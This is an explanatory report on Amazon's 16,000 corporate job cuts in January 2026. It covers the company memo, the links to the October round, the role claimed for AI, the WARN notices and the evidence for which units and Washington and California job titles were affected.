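# Amazon's January 2026 layoffs: who was affected and on what terms

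## What did Amazon announce on 28 January 2026?

On 28 January 2026, Amazon announced that it was cutting about 16,000 corporate roles worldwide. Corporate roles are office jobs, as distinct from the much larger number of jobs in Amazon's warehouses, delivery network and shops. This January round followed an October round of about 14,000 corporate job cuts, announced on 28 October 2025. *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts* (Soper and Bishop, 2026) puts the combined total at 30,000, the largest workforce reduction in the company's history. The previous record was 27,000 jobs, cut in several rounds in late 2022 and 2023.

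### The memo

Beth Galetti, who leads Amazon's human resources organisation, People Experience and Technology (PXT), announced the layoffs in a memo to employees. Amazon published the roughly 300-word memo on its website the same day. The news probably surprised few employees, because the press had been predicting cuts for a week and some staff had received a message about "Project Dawn" by mistake the day before.

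Before giving the number of job cuts, Galetti wrote that Amazon had been working on "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". Layers are levels of management, and ownership is company jargon for giving a person or team clear responsibility for a piece of work and the power to make decisions about it. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had complained the week before at the World Economic Forum in Davos of "the pre-meeting for the pre-meeting for the meeting", and of people who no longer bring recommendations because they know someone will make the decision three meetings later (Nickelsburg, 2026, *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force*). Jassy had also set up an anonymous line for complaints about needless process, which he said drew roughly 1,500 responses and led to more than 450 changes (FOX Business, *Amazon to cut thousands of jobs in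 sweeping corporate layoffs*).

Galetti's stated reasons are a poor guide to who actually lost their jobs. She never wrote that the cuts targeted managers or said what share of them fell on managers, and "increasing ownership" could justify cutting almost any job. Her reasons do sound like a case for cutting middle managers, and Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) described Amazon as the latest company to target managers.

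Galetti then put the cuts at "approximately 16,000 roles across Amazon". She did not break this figure down by country or occupation, nor by business unit, as Hallam (2026) noted at the time in *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize*. Some of the people in those roles could still find other jobs at Amazon, so the number who left because of the January round should be lower than 16,000.

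Amazon said it would give most affected employees in the United States 90 days to look for another job inside the company, with different timing elsewhere to suit local law. Those who found nothing, or chose not to look, would get severance pay, outplacement (help finding a job at another employer, paid for by Amazon) and health insurance benefits "as applicable". Galetti did not specify any amounts.

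She said Amazon would keep hiring in "strategic areas and functions that are critical to our future", but did not name them. She told employees who wondered whether Amazon would now make broad cuts every few months that this was "not our plan", but that every team would continue to "make adjustments as appropriate".

### How the October and January rounds are linked

Galetti presented the January round as the completion of earlier work. Many teams had settled their changes in October, she wrote, but others "did not complete that work until now". Her October memo, also on Amazon's website, had told staff to expect the company to find "additional places we can remove layers" in 2026.

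Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026), published six days before the announcement, reported that managers could choose between making their cuts in October and waiting until the new year. It cited people who had been in briefings on the matter and asked for anonymity. Their account is compatible with Galetti's, which was that some teams were slow to finish planning, but it puts more emphasis on managers who knew in October that cuts were coming and put them off.

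The best evidence that both rounds were part of a single plan is that they add up to a figure leaked before the first. Just before the October round, Reuters reported from three unnamed sources that Amazon meant to cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs (*Amazon targets as many as 30,000 corporate job cuts, sources say*, Tuoi Tre News, 2025). Amazon then announced 14,000 cuts. In the week before the January round, Reuters again reported an overall target of about 30,000, with a second round similar in size to the first, though its sources cautioned that the scope might change, as FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon to cut thousands of jobs in sweeping corporate layoffs* (2026) recounts. The second round was 16,000 jobs, which brought the total to 30,000.

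Galetti did not mention that total in either memo. But the leaked figure proved right three months later, so it is reasonable to think that Amazon had roughly that total in mind all along. The leak does not show whether Amazon had already chosen the teams, let alone the people.

Most people in the October round had 90 days to find another job at Amazon. That period was due to end on Monday 26 January, two days before Amazon announced the next 16,000 cuts.

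### How large the cuts were

Amazon publishes its total headcount every quarter and reported 1,576,000 full-time and part-time employees at the end of December 2025, excluding contractors and temporary staff (Amazon, 2026). The size of its corporate workforce is less certain. The usual figure of about 350,000 comes from a company spokesperson in November 2022 (Fortune, 2023), and Soper and Bishop could find no public update after early 2023. The percentages below are based on these two figures.

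| | Roles cut | Share of about 350,000 corporate employees | Share of 1,576,000 employees in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| October round | 14,000 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| January round | 16,000 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Both rounds | 30,000 | 8.6% | 1.9% |

The two rounds together come to about 8.6% of a corporate workforce of 350,000, which much of the press rounded up to "nearly 10%". That workforce figure dates from 2022, so the actual share could be higher or lower. If Amazon had refilled none of the 27,000 jobs it cut in 2022 and 2023, and hired nobody else, the corporate workforce would have been about 323,000 and the share 9.3%. If the workforce had grown since 2022, the share would be below 8.6%. The public figures don't support an estimate much more precise than "between 8% and 10%".

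The 30,000 total also comes from reporters adding two figures that may not measure the same thing. In October, Galetti wrote that Amazon would cut roles in some areas and hire in others, resulting in "an overall reduction in our corporate workforce of approximately 14,000 roles". Read literally, that is a net figure, after hiring. In January she wrote only that the reductions would affect about 16,000 roles, which reads as a gross figure. She may well have meant the same thing both times, but Amazon's corporate headcount did not necessarily fall by exactly 30,000.

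### What Amazon had said about AI

Galetti did not mention artificial intelligence in the January memo, although Amazon's leaders had been talking about AI and the size of the workforce for months.

In June 2025 Jassy told employees by email that the company would need fewer people in some current jobs and more in others. He expected efficiency gains from AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years (Day and Soper, 2025, *Amazon’s Jassy says AI will reduce company’s corporate ranks*). In the October memo Galetti called AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and argued that Amazon had to be leaner to keep up. Two days later, Jassy told investors on a call that the October round was "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", and not really about money either. "It's culture," he said, according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs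 aren't about AI* (2025). At Davos in January he again denied that Amazon was replacing the people it had laid off with AI. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* compared the June forecast with the leaders' reticence once the cuts came.

The statements are just about compatible. Jassy's forecast covered the next few years, while the denial was about "right now". Galetti argued in October that AI speeds up competition and so rewards a leaner company, which is different from saying that AI can do the work of the people leaving. Employees might understandably not find that distinction comforting.

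Outside observers were mostly skeptical that AI had taken these jobs. Ernie Tedeschi, a former chief economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Axios in October that companies were "under a lot of pressure to tell investors and boards that they're adopting AI", and doubted that headline layoff notices were very informative. *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI and efficiency* (2026), a Reuters article in Tuoi Tre News, reports that two executives at Davos said companies would use AI as an excuse for cuts they meant to make anyway.

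A second theory is that Amazon cut jobs because of how much it was spending on AI. Andy Challenger, of the layoff-tracking firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, told Nickelsburg that big technology companies were under pressure to cut because of what they had invested, and that it was much less clear that AI was replacing jobs. Amazon's accounts give this some support. The company expected about $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, and its free cash flow had fallen from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, mainly because of investment in AI. If a corporate job costs Amazon $300,000 a year, a figure used here only for illustration, cutting 30,000 of them would save $9 billion a year. That is under 5% of the planned capital spending but most of 2025's free cash flow. The saving could therefore have mattered, but this doesn't show that it was the motive, and Jassy had said that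 money was not really the reason for the October round.

Amazon's other explanation was that it had hired too many people during the pandemic. Matt McClain, who worked in workforce planning there until the October round, told Nickelsburg, however, that "we actually hired what we needed at the time" and that the company then needed fewer people. Two senior employees still at Amazon said anonymously that managers now expected them to make up for lost colleagues by using AI tools. If they are right, AI affected what happened after the cuts even if it didn't cause them.

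### WARN notices and their two dates

Amazon published no breakdown of the 16,000, so much of the detailed public evidence about who they were comes from WARN notices. These notices are required by the *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, a 1988 U.S. law under which businesses with 100 or more employees must give workers and government 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff or closure. Broadly, a mass layoff means that at least 500 people lose their jobs at a single site within 30 days, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the staff there. An employer that breaks the rule can owe each worker up to 60 days of back pay and benefits.

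The notice goes to each affected employee, or to their union if there is one, and to the state and the chief elected official of the local government. The government copies are the useful ones for working out what happened. The federal regulations, eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), require them to include the address of the site, the expected date of the first separation, and the job titles affected with the number of people in each. An employer may instead send a shorter version with only the total number of people, and keep the job titles on file for officials who ask. State laws can require longer notice, in which case the state and federal periods run at the same time.

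Each layoff therefore has a notice date, when the employer gives notice, and a separation date, when the job ends. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Worker’s Guide to Advance Notice of Closings and Layoffs*, an employee's notice must state the separation date or give a 14-day window for it. In everyday speech, people are "laid off" when they get the news, but under the regulations the layoff date is the last day of employment, which can be months later. Sixty days from 28 January 2026 is 29 March. Ninety days, the time Amazon offered most of its US employees to look for another role, is 28 April.

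Employees may do no work in between. In October Galetti emailed those affected that "you are no longer required to perform work on Amazon's behalf", according to a Reuters story in Zawya. They still had jobs, which probably helps explain why Amazon's total headcount fell by only 2,000 between the end of September and the end of December 2025, the quarter in which it announced 14,000 cuts. Hiring elsewhere in the company could also have offset many departures, but most people in the October round were probably still employees on 31 December.

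Because of this gap, the number in a filing is a forecast. The regulations call for the best information the employer has when it serves the notice. An employee who gets notice in January and moves to another Amazon job in March never loses employment but is still counted in the January filing.

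## Which business units lost jobs, and how is that known?

Amazon published no breakdown of the January layoffs by business unit. It declined to tell the trade publication CIO Dive which departments were affected, according to CIO Dive's sister publication HR Dive. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026) also noted that the company had not named the units or locations.

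WARN notices do not show which business units lost jobs, because federal regulations require them to list sites and job titles, not units. The public knows about the units from journalists' sources, a few internal messages, and employees who said where they had worked.

Calling a unit "affected" also means little, because almost every large unit probably lost somebody. The January round came to about 4.6% of Amazon's corporate workforce, so a unit with 5,000 office staff would have lost about 230 if the cuts had fallen evenly. They probably did not, since Galetti wrote that many teams had finished their changes in October. The share of staff each unit lost would be much more useful, but no public source gives it for any unit.

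### Where the usual list comes from

Press coverage often lists four units: Amazon Web Services (AWS), retail, Prime Video and human resources. The list comes from Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon plans thousands more corporate job cuts next week, sources say* (2026), published on 22 January, six days before the announcement. Two people, who asked for anonymity because Amazon had not authorised them to discuss its plans, told Reuters that jobs in the four units were "slated to be affected". They also said the details could change, and the full scope was unclear. An Amazon spokesperson declined to comment.

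The list therefore described planned cuts. Reuters's story of 27 January, republished by Allwork.Space as *Amazon Flubs Wednesday Layoff With Errant Internal Email To AWS Staff* (2026), still listed the four units as "slated" for cuts. On the day of the announcement, *What Amazon told employees about axing 16 000 jobs* (Dabo, 2026) stated as fact that the cuts reached "cloud computing, retail, human resources and media", although Amazon had by then confirmed the cuts but not the list.

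The two sources deserve some trust because they were right about the rough size of the layoffs and close on the date. But they could have known this much about the plan without knowing the final choice of teams.

Better evidence arrived on 28 January, when Reuters heard from people who had lost their jobs, through online posts or emails to the agency. They worked in several parts of AWS and in advertising, devices, last-mile delivery, Prime Video, the Alexa voice assistant team and elsewhere, according to the Reuters report, which Virginia Business republished. These accounts concern cuts that had already happened, but the report gave no number of employees for any unit, and people who post about losing a job are not a random sample of those who lost one. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees to prioritize growth areas* (2026) said only that Reuters had reported which teams were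 affected, so its readers could not tell that the information came from employees.

Only AWS and Prime Video are on both the planned list and the employees' list. Human resources is missing from the employees' list, and retail is on it only if last-mile delivery counts as retail. This is weak evidence that those two units lost no jobs, because the employees' list was openly incomplete. But it does make the evidence of job losses weaker for human resources and retail than for AWS and Prime Video.

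### Amazon Web Services and "Project Dawn"

AWS rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations over the internet. It is Amazon's most profitable business, with revenue running at $132 billion a year, according to CRN's *AWS Layoffs Hit US And Canada Employees As Amazon Sheds 16,000 Jobs*. The evidence of job losses is stronger for AWS than for any other unit, partly because of a mistake.

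Late on Tuesday 27 January, an executive assistant sent a number of Amazon workers a calendar invitation for a meeting the next morning. It contained a draft email from Colleen Aubrey, the senior vice president of applied AI solutions at AWS. Capital Business' *Amazon accidentally sends email confirming layoffs* (2026), a BBC report, gives the invitation's title as "Send project Dawn email", while Bloomberg's *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026) gives it as "Project Dawn". The longer title sounds like a reminder, so somebody may have meant to make a private calendar note to send the email on Wednesday and invited its intended readers by accident. This is a guess, and Amazon declined to comment to the BBC.

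The email was written as if the layoffs had already happened. It said that affected colleagues in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica had been told, but they had not. It also referred to a message from Galetti that had not yet appeared. AWS employees wrote on Slack that the meeting disappeared almost immediately, according to the Reuters story in Allwork.Space. Many AWS employees spent the night knowing that layoffs were coming but not whether they would lose their jobs.

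The BBC took "Project Dawn" to be the code name for the job cuts, while GeekWire, citing Business Insider, described it as an internal efficiency initiative. These may be the same thing. Aubrey's email called the changes a continuation of more than a year's work, which it described in the same words about layers, ownership and bureaucracy that Galetti used the next morning.

The email showed that a company-wide layoff was about to happen, but it is weaker evidence about AWS in particular. Aubrey wrote that the decisions would "position our organization and AWS for future success", which strongly suggests that AWS was losing people. However, an AWS executive might also write to her staff about cuts that fell mostly elsewhere. None of the news organisations that saw the email reported that it said how many jobs AWS would lose or named a team.

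Soon after the announcement, Aubrey and Prasad Kalyanaraman, the vice president of AWS infrastructure, sent AWS employees a second message, a memo saying that notifications to "impacted colleagues in our organization" were complete in the US and Canada. Business Insider first reported the memo, and Amazon confirmed to CRN that it was genuine. AWS said it had notified the vast majority of its departing employees on 28 January. Of the units usually listed, AWS is therefore the only one whose job losses Amazon confirmed at the time.

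The confirmed memo also makes Tuesday night's email hard to doubt. In the memo, Aubrey and Kalyanaraman called the decisions difficult and "made thoughtfully as we position our organization for future success". This is almost exactly a sentence from the email with the words "and AWS" removed, evidently because the draft was reused.

Almost nothing is publicly known about which parts of AWS lost jobs. Amazon declined to tell CRN how many AWS employees were leaving, what roles they held or which segments they worked in. CRN instead used the job titles in Amazon's Washington State filing, which include solutions architects and many software developers, but that filing covers Amazon as a whole.

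Halverson interviewed a laid-off AWS security engineer for *Amazon cuts thousands of jobs, leaving workers feeling 'expendable'*. The engineer asked for anonymity to protect his job prospects. His phone had prompted him at 3 a.m. to re-enter his Amazon password, which no longer worked, and he then found the news in his email. He said he had been working 80 hours a week instead of 40 since the October round because he and others felt extreme pressure to do more. His account shows that AWS security lost at least one engineer and that working longer hours did not necessarily protect people from being laid off. It does not show whether security fared worse than other teams.

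### Retail

Amazon's retail business, which the company calls Stores, runs its online shops. The evidence that it lost jobs in January comes mainly from the two anonymous sources of 22 January. The employees in last-mile delivery, which takes parcels from a local depot to the customer's door, provide some further evidence, because the office staff who plan those deliveries work closely with the retail business. It is unclear whether Amazon would count them as retail staff.

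The grocery store closures make this unit's job losses harder to determine. On Tuesday 27 January, Amazon said it was closing its Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go shops and cut jobs in the divisions that ran them, without disclosing how many. Reuters, in a story republished by Virginia Business, described this as the start of the corporate job cuts. Galetti did not mention the closures in her memo the next day. People who worked in the shops did not hold corporate roles, so they should not be in the 16,000. The office staff behind those shops could be, but Amazon has not said publicly whether they are. A report of retail jobs lost that week could therefore refer to the January round, the grocery store closures or both.

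Even so, retail probably lost some jobs. It is one of Amazon's largest businesses, and the company had already cut about 200 jobs from its North America stores group in January 2025, according to Chain Store Age. The News International's *Amazon announces 1,000 corporate job cuts, primarily targeting retail division* (2026) reports that Amazon cut retail again in October 2026, when it eliminated fewer than 1,000 corporate roles, most of them in Stores.

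### Prime Video

The two anonymous sources named Prime Video, Amazon's film and television streaming service, before the cuts, and employees later told Reuters or wrote online that they had lost jobs there. These accounts are probably independent, since people briefed on a confidential plan are unlikely to be the ones surprised by it a week later. Together they are strong evidence that Prime Video lost jobs, although no one has publicly identified the teams affected. Chain Store Age records several hundred earlier job cuts, in January 2024, across Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, the company's film and television producer.

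### Human resources

Galetti leads PXT, the human resources organisation, which handles matters such as recruitment. If the January round included PXT, she was announcing cuts to her own staff, though she did not say so.

The evidence for PXT is the weakest of the four cases, because only the forecast of 22 January is specific to the January round. Other reports about PXT concern the October round. Two weeks before that round, Fortune (2025) reported, citing several anonymous sources, that Amazon was preparing to cut up to 15% of its human resources staff. Matt McClain, the workforce planner who spoke to Nickelsburg, worked in talent acquisition, Amazon's term for recruitment, until he lost his job in October. He said demand for recruiters "drops so drastically" when a company stops growing quickly.

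The October evidence could point either way. A company cutting 30,000 jobs needs fewer recruiters, so they were still an obvious target in January. But if PXT had made most of its planned cuts in October, it may have been one of the teams that Galetti said had already finished. On balance, PXT probably lost some jobs in January, because the two sources were right about so much else. Still, the January cuts in human resources were only forecast, while those in AWS were confirmed. Amazon did later confirm cuts in human resources, along with Kindle, books and Amazon Business, but those came in December 2026 (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*).

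### Alexa, devices, advertising and other units

Employees of Alexa, advertising and the devices business, which makes Amazon's own hardware, told Reuters or wrote online that they had lost their jobs. The usual list of affected units leaves these out, although the evidence for them is better than for human resources.

The January layoffs also affected successful parts of Amazon, including advertising and AWS. Advertising revenue had reached $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 22% on the year before, according to PPC Land, and AWS was highly profitable. Reuters described Jassy as trying to abandon underperforming businesses, which fits the grocery shops but not these two units. Amanda Goodall, a workforce strategist, made a similar claim about profitable teams in an X post reported by Storyboard18, but her post is much weaker evidence than the AWS memo.

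PPC Land also lists Amazon's Kindle e-reader business and supply chain optimisation, the work of deciding where to hold stock and how to move it, but gives no source for either. Both are plausible, but much of the article relies on Reddit and LinkedIn posts by people whose employment nobody had checked, so both claims need better support.

It is also unclear whether Amazon's video games business lost jobs. Shortly after the announcement, the Bloomberg journalist Jason Schreier wrote on Bluesky that Christoph Hartmann, the head of Amazon Game Studios, was leaving. Schreier linked the departure to Amazon's retreat from PC and console games in favour of Luna, its cloud gaming service. Despite its headline, 80 Level's *Amazon Fires 16,000, Allegedly Including Amazon Game Studios Director* (2026) cautions that Hartmann may have left voluntarily and that nobody had confirmed a link to the layoffs.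 Even if he was laid off, that would be little evidence of job losses in the rest of the studio.

### How strong the evidence is for each unit

The confidence ratings below cover only whether a unit lost any corporate jobs in the January round, not how many it lost.

| Unit | Best evidence for January | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Internal memo that Amazon confirmed to CRN | Practically certain |
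| Prime Video | Anonymous forecast in Reuters, then employees' accounts in Virginia Business | High |
| Alexa and devices | Employees' accounts in Virginia Business | High |
| Advertising | Employees' accounts in Virginia Business | High |
| Last-mile delivery | Employees' accounts in Virginia Business | High |
| Retail | Anonymous forecast in Reuters, with some support from delivery employees | Fairly high |
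| Human resources (PXT) | Anonymous forecast in Reuters only | Moderate |
| Kindle and supply chain optimisation | Mention without a source in PPC Land | Low |
| Games | Reported exit of one executive in 80 Level | Low |

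## Which jobs were cut in Washington State?

Amazon would not say how many of the 16,000 worked in and around Seattle, where it has its main headquarters. "We aren't breaking down by city," a spokesperson told the news service The Center Square, whose report Dailyfly carried as *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs*. But Amazon had to send Washington State a WARN notice, dated 30 January, which the state's Employment Security Department published on 2 February. Its list of job titles is the most detailed public evidence of which jobs were cut in the January round.

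### Where the 2,198 people worked

The notice covered 2,198 employees. Halverson reports in *Amazon lays off almost 2,200 Seattle-area employees* that more than 1,400 worked in Seattle and about 630 in Bellevue, across Lake Washington. AllMind AI's *Amazon layoffs set to hit Washington corporate workforce hard*, an automated news summary for investors, gives exact figures: 1,407 in Seattle, 626 in Bellevue, 30 in Redmond, 19 at seven fulfilment centres (warehouses that pack and ship orders) and 116 working remotely.

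Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025) also gives 116 as the number of remote workers in the October round. The match is probably a coincidence, because the five figures here add up to 2,198 and fit the rounded ones in the press, but the automated summary could have made a mistake.

Two larger figures for Washington have also been published. Newsweek's figure of about 2,600, in the Miami Herald's *Amazon layoffs hit four states this week*, evidently includes the 401 people who worked in Amazon's closing grocery shops. WARN Firehose (2026), a website that compiles layoff notices, reports 8,051 workers at risk of layoff across all Washington employers in the last week of January. This is far too high because the site counted most notices twice and included Amazon's October notice. Corrected for those errors, the total is 2,874 workers, about three quarters of them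 Amazon corporate staff.

Amazon planned the first separations for 28 April, 90 days after it told employees, and the last for late June. Internal transfers probably kept the number who left below 2,198.

### The job titles

Software development engineers were the largest group cut, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon’s most recent layoffs impact more than 2,000 Seattle-area employees*. Amazon grades them from I (entry level) through II to III (senior). CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* reported that all three grades were among the biggest cuts and that they came to "hundreds" of jobs, but did not give a number for each grade. Those numbers would help to test, roughly, whether Amazon cut programmers because AI tools could do their routine work, since the entry-level grade might then be expected to lose the largest share of its people.

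More than half of the 2,198 people laid off worked in what GeekWire called Amazon's core product and engineering organisations. Besides software engineers, they included many engineering managers, programme managers (who coordinate work across several teams) and technical product managers (who decide what a piece of software should do). Neither GeekWire nor CRN published a count for any of these three kinds of manager.

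In the rest of the list, CRN found hundreds of jobs in other technical fields, including data, security, quality assurance and business intelligence engineering. Amazon also cut applied scientists, research scientists, economists, designers and business analysts. On the commercial side, it cut account executives, sales operations staff and solutions architects, who help customers design their computer systems.

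Dozens more worked as administrative staff, executive assistants or human resources assistants. Those with human resources titles probably worked in PXT, so the Washington list makes it considerably more likely that PXT lost jobs in January. The only other evidence for those cuts was an anonymous forecast.

The cuts also included some fairly senior jobs. CRN found directors of finance, software development, research science, design and creative marketing among the jobs cut. It described these as top executive roles, which slightly overstates their rank, since Amazon has vice presidents and senior vice presidents above its directors. Below director level, the cuts included senior managers in software development, data engineering, programme management and applied science.

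### Was Amazon removing layers?

Galetti's first stated reason for the cuts was "reducing layers", and according to GeekWire, the job titles were consistent with that. The list includes many "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in software and product teams. This is good evidence that managers lost their jobs, but it doesn't show that they were cut at a higher rate than other employees.

It is hard to count the managers who were cut from job titles alone. CRN wrote that Amazon had cut hundreds of managers, but it included product managers, programme managers and customer success managers, who look after existing clients. A software development manager runs a team of engineers, while a product manager may have no staff. Senior job titles can also mislead. GeekWire connected Amazon's October cuts to senior and principal staff with the push to reduce bureaucracy, but a principal engineer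 is usually a very experienced engineer with no team to manage, so laying one off usually does not remove a level of management.

Neither outlet counted the managers in the January list. GeekWire found "manager-level" titles for more than 500 of the 2,303 Washington employees in the October round, or about 22%, but did not explain which titles it included. The same mix in January would mean about 480 managers and 1,720 non-managers, though this is only a guess.

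Most employees are not managers, so most of the people cut would probably not be managers either. Telling whether Amazon was targeting managers requires knowing how many it had before the layoffs. The table shows how much the answer depends on that number, using October's figures and assuming 50,000 corporate employees in Washington.

| If this many of the 50,000 were managers | Managers who lost their jobs | Non-managers who lost their jobs |
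|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 (20%) | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 12,500 (25%) | 4.0% | 4.8% |

If Amazon had 5,000 managers, it cut them at two and a half times the rate of other employees, but if it had 12,500, it cut them at a lower rate than other employees. The list of job titles doesn't indicate which number is right.

A high layoff rate among managers would not prove that Amazon removed layers of management either. A layer is removed when a manager leaves and the team starts reporting to that manager's boss. If Amazon instead closed the whole team, the manager's title would still be on the list, but the rest of the company would have as many layers as before. Amazon could also remove a layer without layoffs by making managers ordinary engineers again, and this would not appear in a WARN notice.

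The list makes it hard to believe that removing layers of management was the main purpose of the layoffs. Laying off an engineer who manages nobody removes no layer, and Amazon laid off hundreds of engineers in Washington alone. If the mix of jobs was similar to October's, more than three quarters of the people on the January list managed nobody. Galetti's other two reasons could explain some of those cuts, but a wish to employ fewer people would explain them at least as well.

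### How the October cuts differed

Amazon's October notice in Washington was almost the same size, which makes the two lists easy to compare.

| | October round | January round |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in the Washington notice | 2,303 | 2,198 |
| Share of the worldwide round | 16% | 14% |
| Seattle | About 1,800 | 1,407 |
| Bellevue | At most about 390 | 626 |
| Software development engineers | More than 600 | Hundreds |
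| Manager-level titles | More than 500 | No comparable count |

Axios reported the October total for Seattle, which included 361 jobs in the Doppler tower on Seventh Avenue. Subtracting Seattle's cuts and the 116 remote workers leaves about 390 people for Bellevue and everywhere else. Bellevue therefore lost far more jobs in January than in October, although Amazon had been expanding its offices there.

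Software engineers were the largest group in both the October and January rounds, but the October cuts extended further into corporate support and commercial work. According to GeekWire, they included legal, tax and advertising sales jobs that were largely absent in January, and also affected the video games division. Recruiters and other human resources staff made up a significant part of the October list. GeekWire described the January cuts as more focused on the core technology organisation.

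This difference fits Galetti's account that teams finished at different times. Many support and commercial departments seem to have made their cuts in October, and many technology teams in January. Engineers made up more than a quarter of the October list, but nobody has published their share of the January list, so it is unclear whether it was larger.

The Washington list includes no advertising sales jobs, while advertising employees told Reuters or wrote online that they had lost their jobs in January. These can both be true, because Amazon's advertising business also employs engineers, and many of its salespeople may work outside Washington. The list is therefore poor evidence that a whole business unit had no layoffs.

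### The effect on the Seattle area

Amazon seems to have cut corporate jobs in its home region at about the same rate as worldwide. It employed more than 50,000 corporate workers in the Seattle region, according to GeekWire. Using 50,000 as the base, the January notice covered 4.4% of them, compared with 4.6% of corporate staff worldwide. The two rounds together covered 4,501 people in Washington, or 9.0%, compared with 8.6% worldwide. Both headcounts are too rough for these small differences to be meaningful.

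That is some evidence against the local political argument that tech companies are looking to move jobs out of Washington. Mark Harmsworth of the Washington Policy Center, a think tank, told The Center Square that AI and normal downsizing had caused the tech layoffs, but also that tech companies were "certainly looking at other states to relocate employees to". Harmsworth expected something more significant if the state went ahead with new taxes. If Amazon had used the January round to move work out of Washington, the state should have lost a clearly larger share of its staff than other places did. Amazon could still shift jobs elsewhere through hiring, which would not appear in a layoff notice.

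The layoffs followed a year in which the Seattle region lost 12,900 jobs across all sectors, its first annual decline since 2009, according to Puget Sound Regional Council figures in GeekWire's report. Halverson put tech layoffs in Washington at almost 9,800 between January 2025 and early February 2026. If that total includes both Amazon rounds, as it appears to, Amazon accounted for nearly half. Microsoft, which cut more than 3,200 jobs in the state in 2025, accounted for about a third.

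On the day of the January announcement, Nickelsburg reported that tech layoffs had driven unemployment in the Seattle metropolitan area to 5.1%, well above the national average. Amazon's two rounds of layoffs can't have contributed much to that figure, because most of the people affected were still on the payroll until that week. Slow hiring and earlier layoffs at Microsoft and elsewhere are a better explanation.

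If Amazon told people to stop work at once, as it had in October, about 1,400 of them stopped commuting to its Seattle offices at least three months before their jobs ended, so nearby cafés and restaurants would have noticed the cuts early. Jon Scholes, president of the Downtown Seattle Association, warned after both rounds about the effects on the wider community. His concerns in October included the city's tax base, and with reason, since Axios reported that ten companies, nine of them in tech, paid about 75% of Seattle's payroll tax. Seattle's office vacancy was also at a record high before the January cuts.

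Amazon's workforce in Washington began to shrink before either round, falling between 2023 and 2024 for the first time in the company's history, according to a GeekWire analysis cited by the Seattle public radio station KUOW. Later notices in 2026 were much smaller than January's. Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs in Washington*, reported one in August, and Bishop (2026), in *Filing*, reported another in November that covered about 95 jobs.

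People looking for new work in the spring faced a lot of competition. Washington had more than 11,000 tech layoffs in the year to April 2026, more than any state except California, according to research by the workforce data company Revelio Labs described in *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country* (Nickelsburg, 2026). Lisa Simon, Revelio's chief economist, thought the drop in hiring mattered more than the layoffs, which were still a tiny fraction of the labour market. In May, Amazon still had more job openings in Washington than any other company.

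## What do the California, Virginia and New Jersey filings show?

In the last week of January 2026, Amazon gave layoff notices to the corporate staff in the January round and to workers at its closing Amazon Fresh supermarkets and Amazon Go convenience shops. The shop workers are not part of the 16,000. The two sets of notices are easy to mix up because they reached state governments within days of each other, mostly with the same separation date of 28 April. Together, they cover many more shop workers than office workers.

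Amazon attributed the closures to the shops not yet having "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion", not to bureaucracy. In Washington State, it filed a separate notice for the 401 people at the sites it was closing, according to Dailyfly's *Amazon Files Notice for over 2,000 Job Cuts in Washington State* (2026). GeekWire wrote that the shop cuts "appear to be separate" from the corporate ones.

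The 16,000 job cuts probably include some office staff who supported the shops. Wahba (2026), in *Amazon is closing its futuristic Go and Fresh stores*, reported that some of the 16,000 layoffs were related to the closures, but gave no source. This is plausible, because a supermarket chain needs office staff to choose products and plan deliveries.

### California

The California Employment Development Department publishes a list of the notices it receives, with the address and number of people affected at each site. On the day of Galetti's memo, the department said it had not yet received a notice from Amazon, according to an Associated Press story in ARLnow, a local news site in Arlington, Virginia. According to the department's list, the shop notices arrived that same day, 28 January, and the office notices arrived on 30 January.

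The shops and offices are easy to tell apart on the list. Amazon dated the shop notices 28 January, and the state classes all 22 as permanent closures. It dated the office notices 29 January, and the state classes all 27 as layoffs. Every shop also has a site code beginning with M, such as MAB1, while most office codes start with the letters of a nearby airport, such as LAX16 in Santa Monica.

The office entries add up to 1,025 people.

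| City | Entries | Corporate employees |
|---|---|---|
| Sunnyvale | 6 | 272 |
| Santa Clara | 3 | 233 |
| San Francisco | 2 | 103 |
| Santa Monica | 3 | 93 |
| East Palo Alto | 1 | 89 |
| Irvine | 5 | 89 |
| San Diego | 6 | 74 |
| Mountain View | 1 | 72 |
| **Total** | **27** | **1,025** |

Three quarters of them (769) worked in the San Francisco Bay Area, mostly in Silicon Valley. The largest entry is for 141 people at an office on Olcott Street in Santa Clara. Three entries are for one person each.

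The 22 shop entries total 3,855 people, ranging from 131 at the North Hollywood shop to 215 at the Woodland Hills shop. Nine of the shops, with 1,569 of the affected people, were in Los Angeles County, and most of the others were elsewhere in Southern California. Shop workers made up about 94% of Amazon's layoffs in Los Angeles County that week. None of the shops was in the Bay Area, so an Amazon layoff figure for Silicon Valley that week covers only corporate employees.

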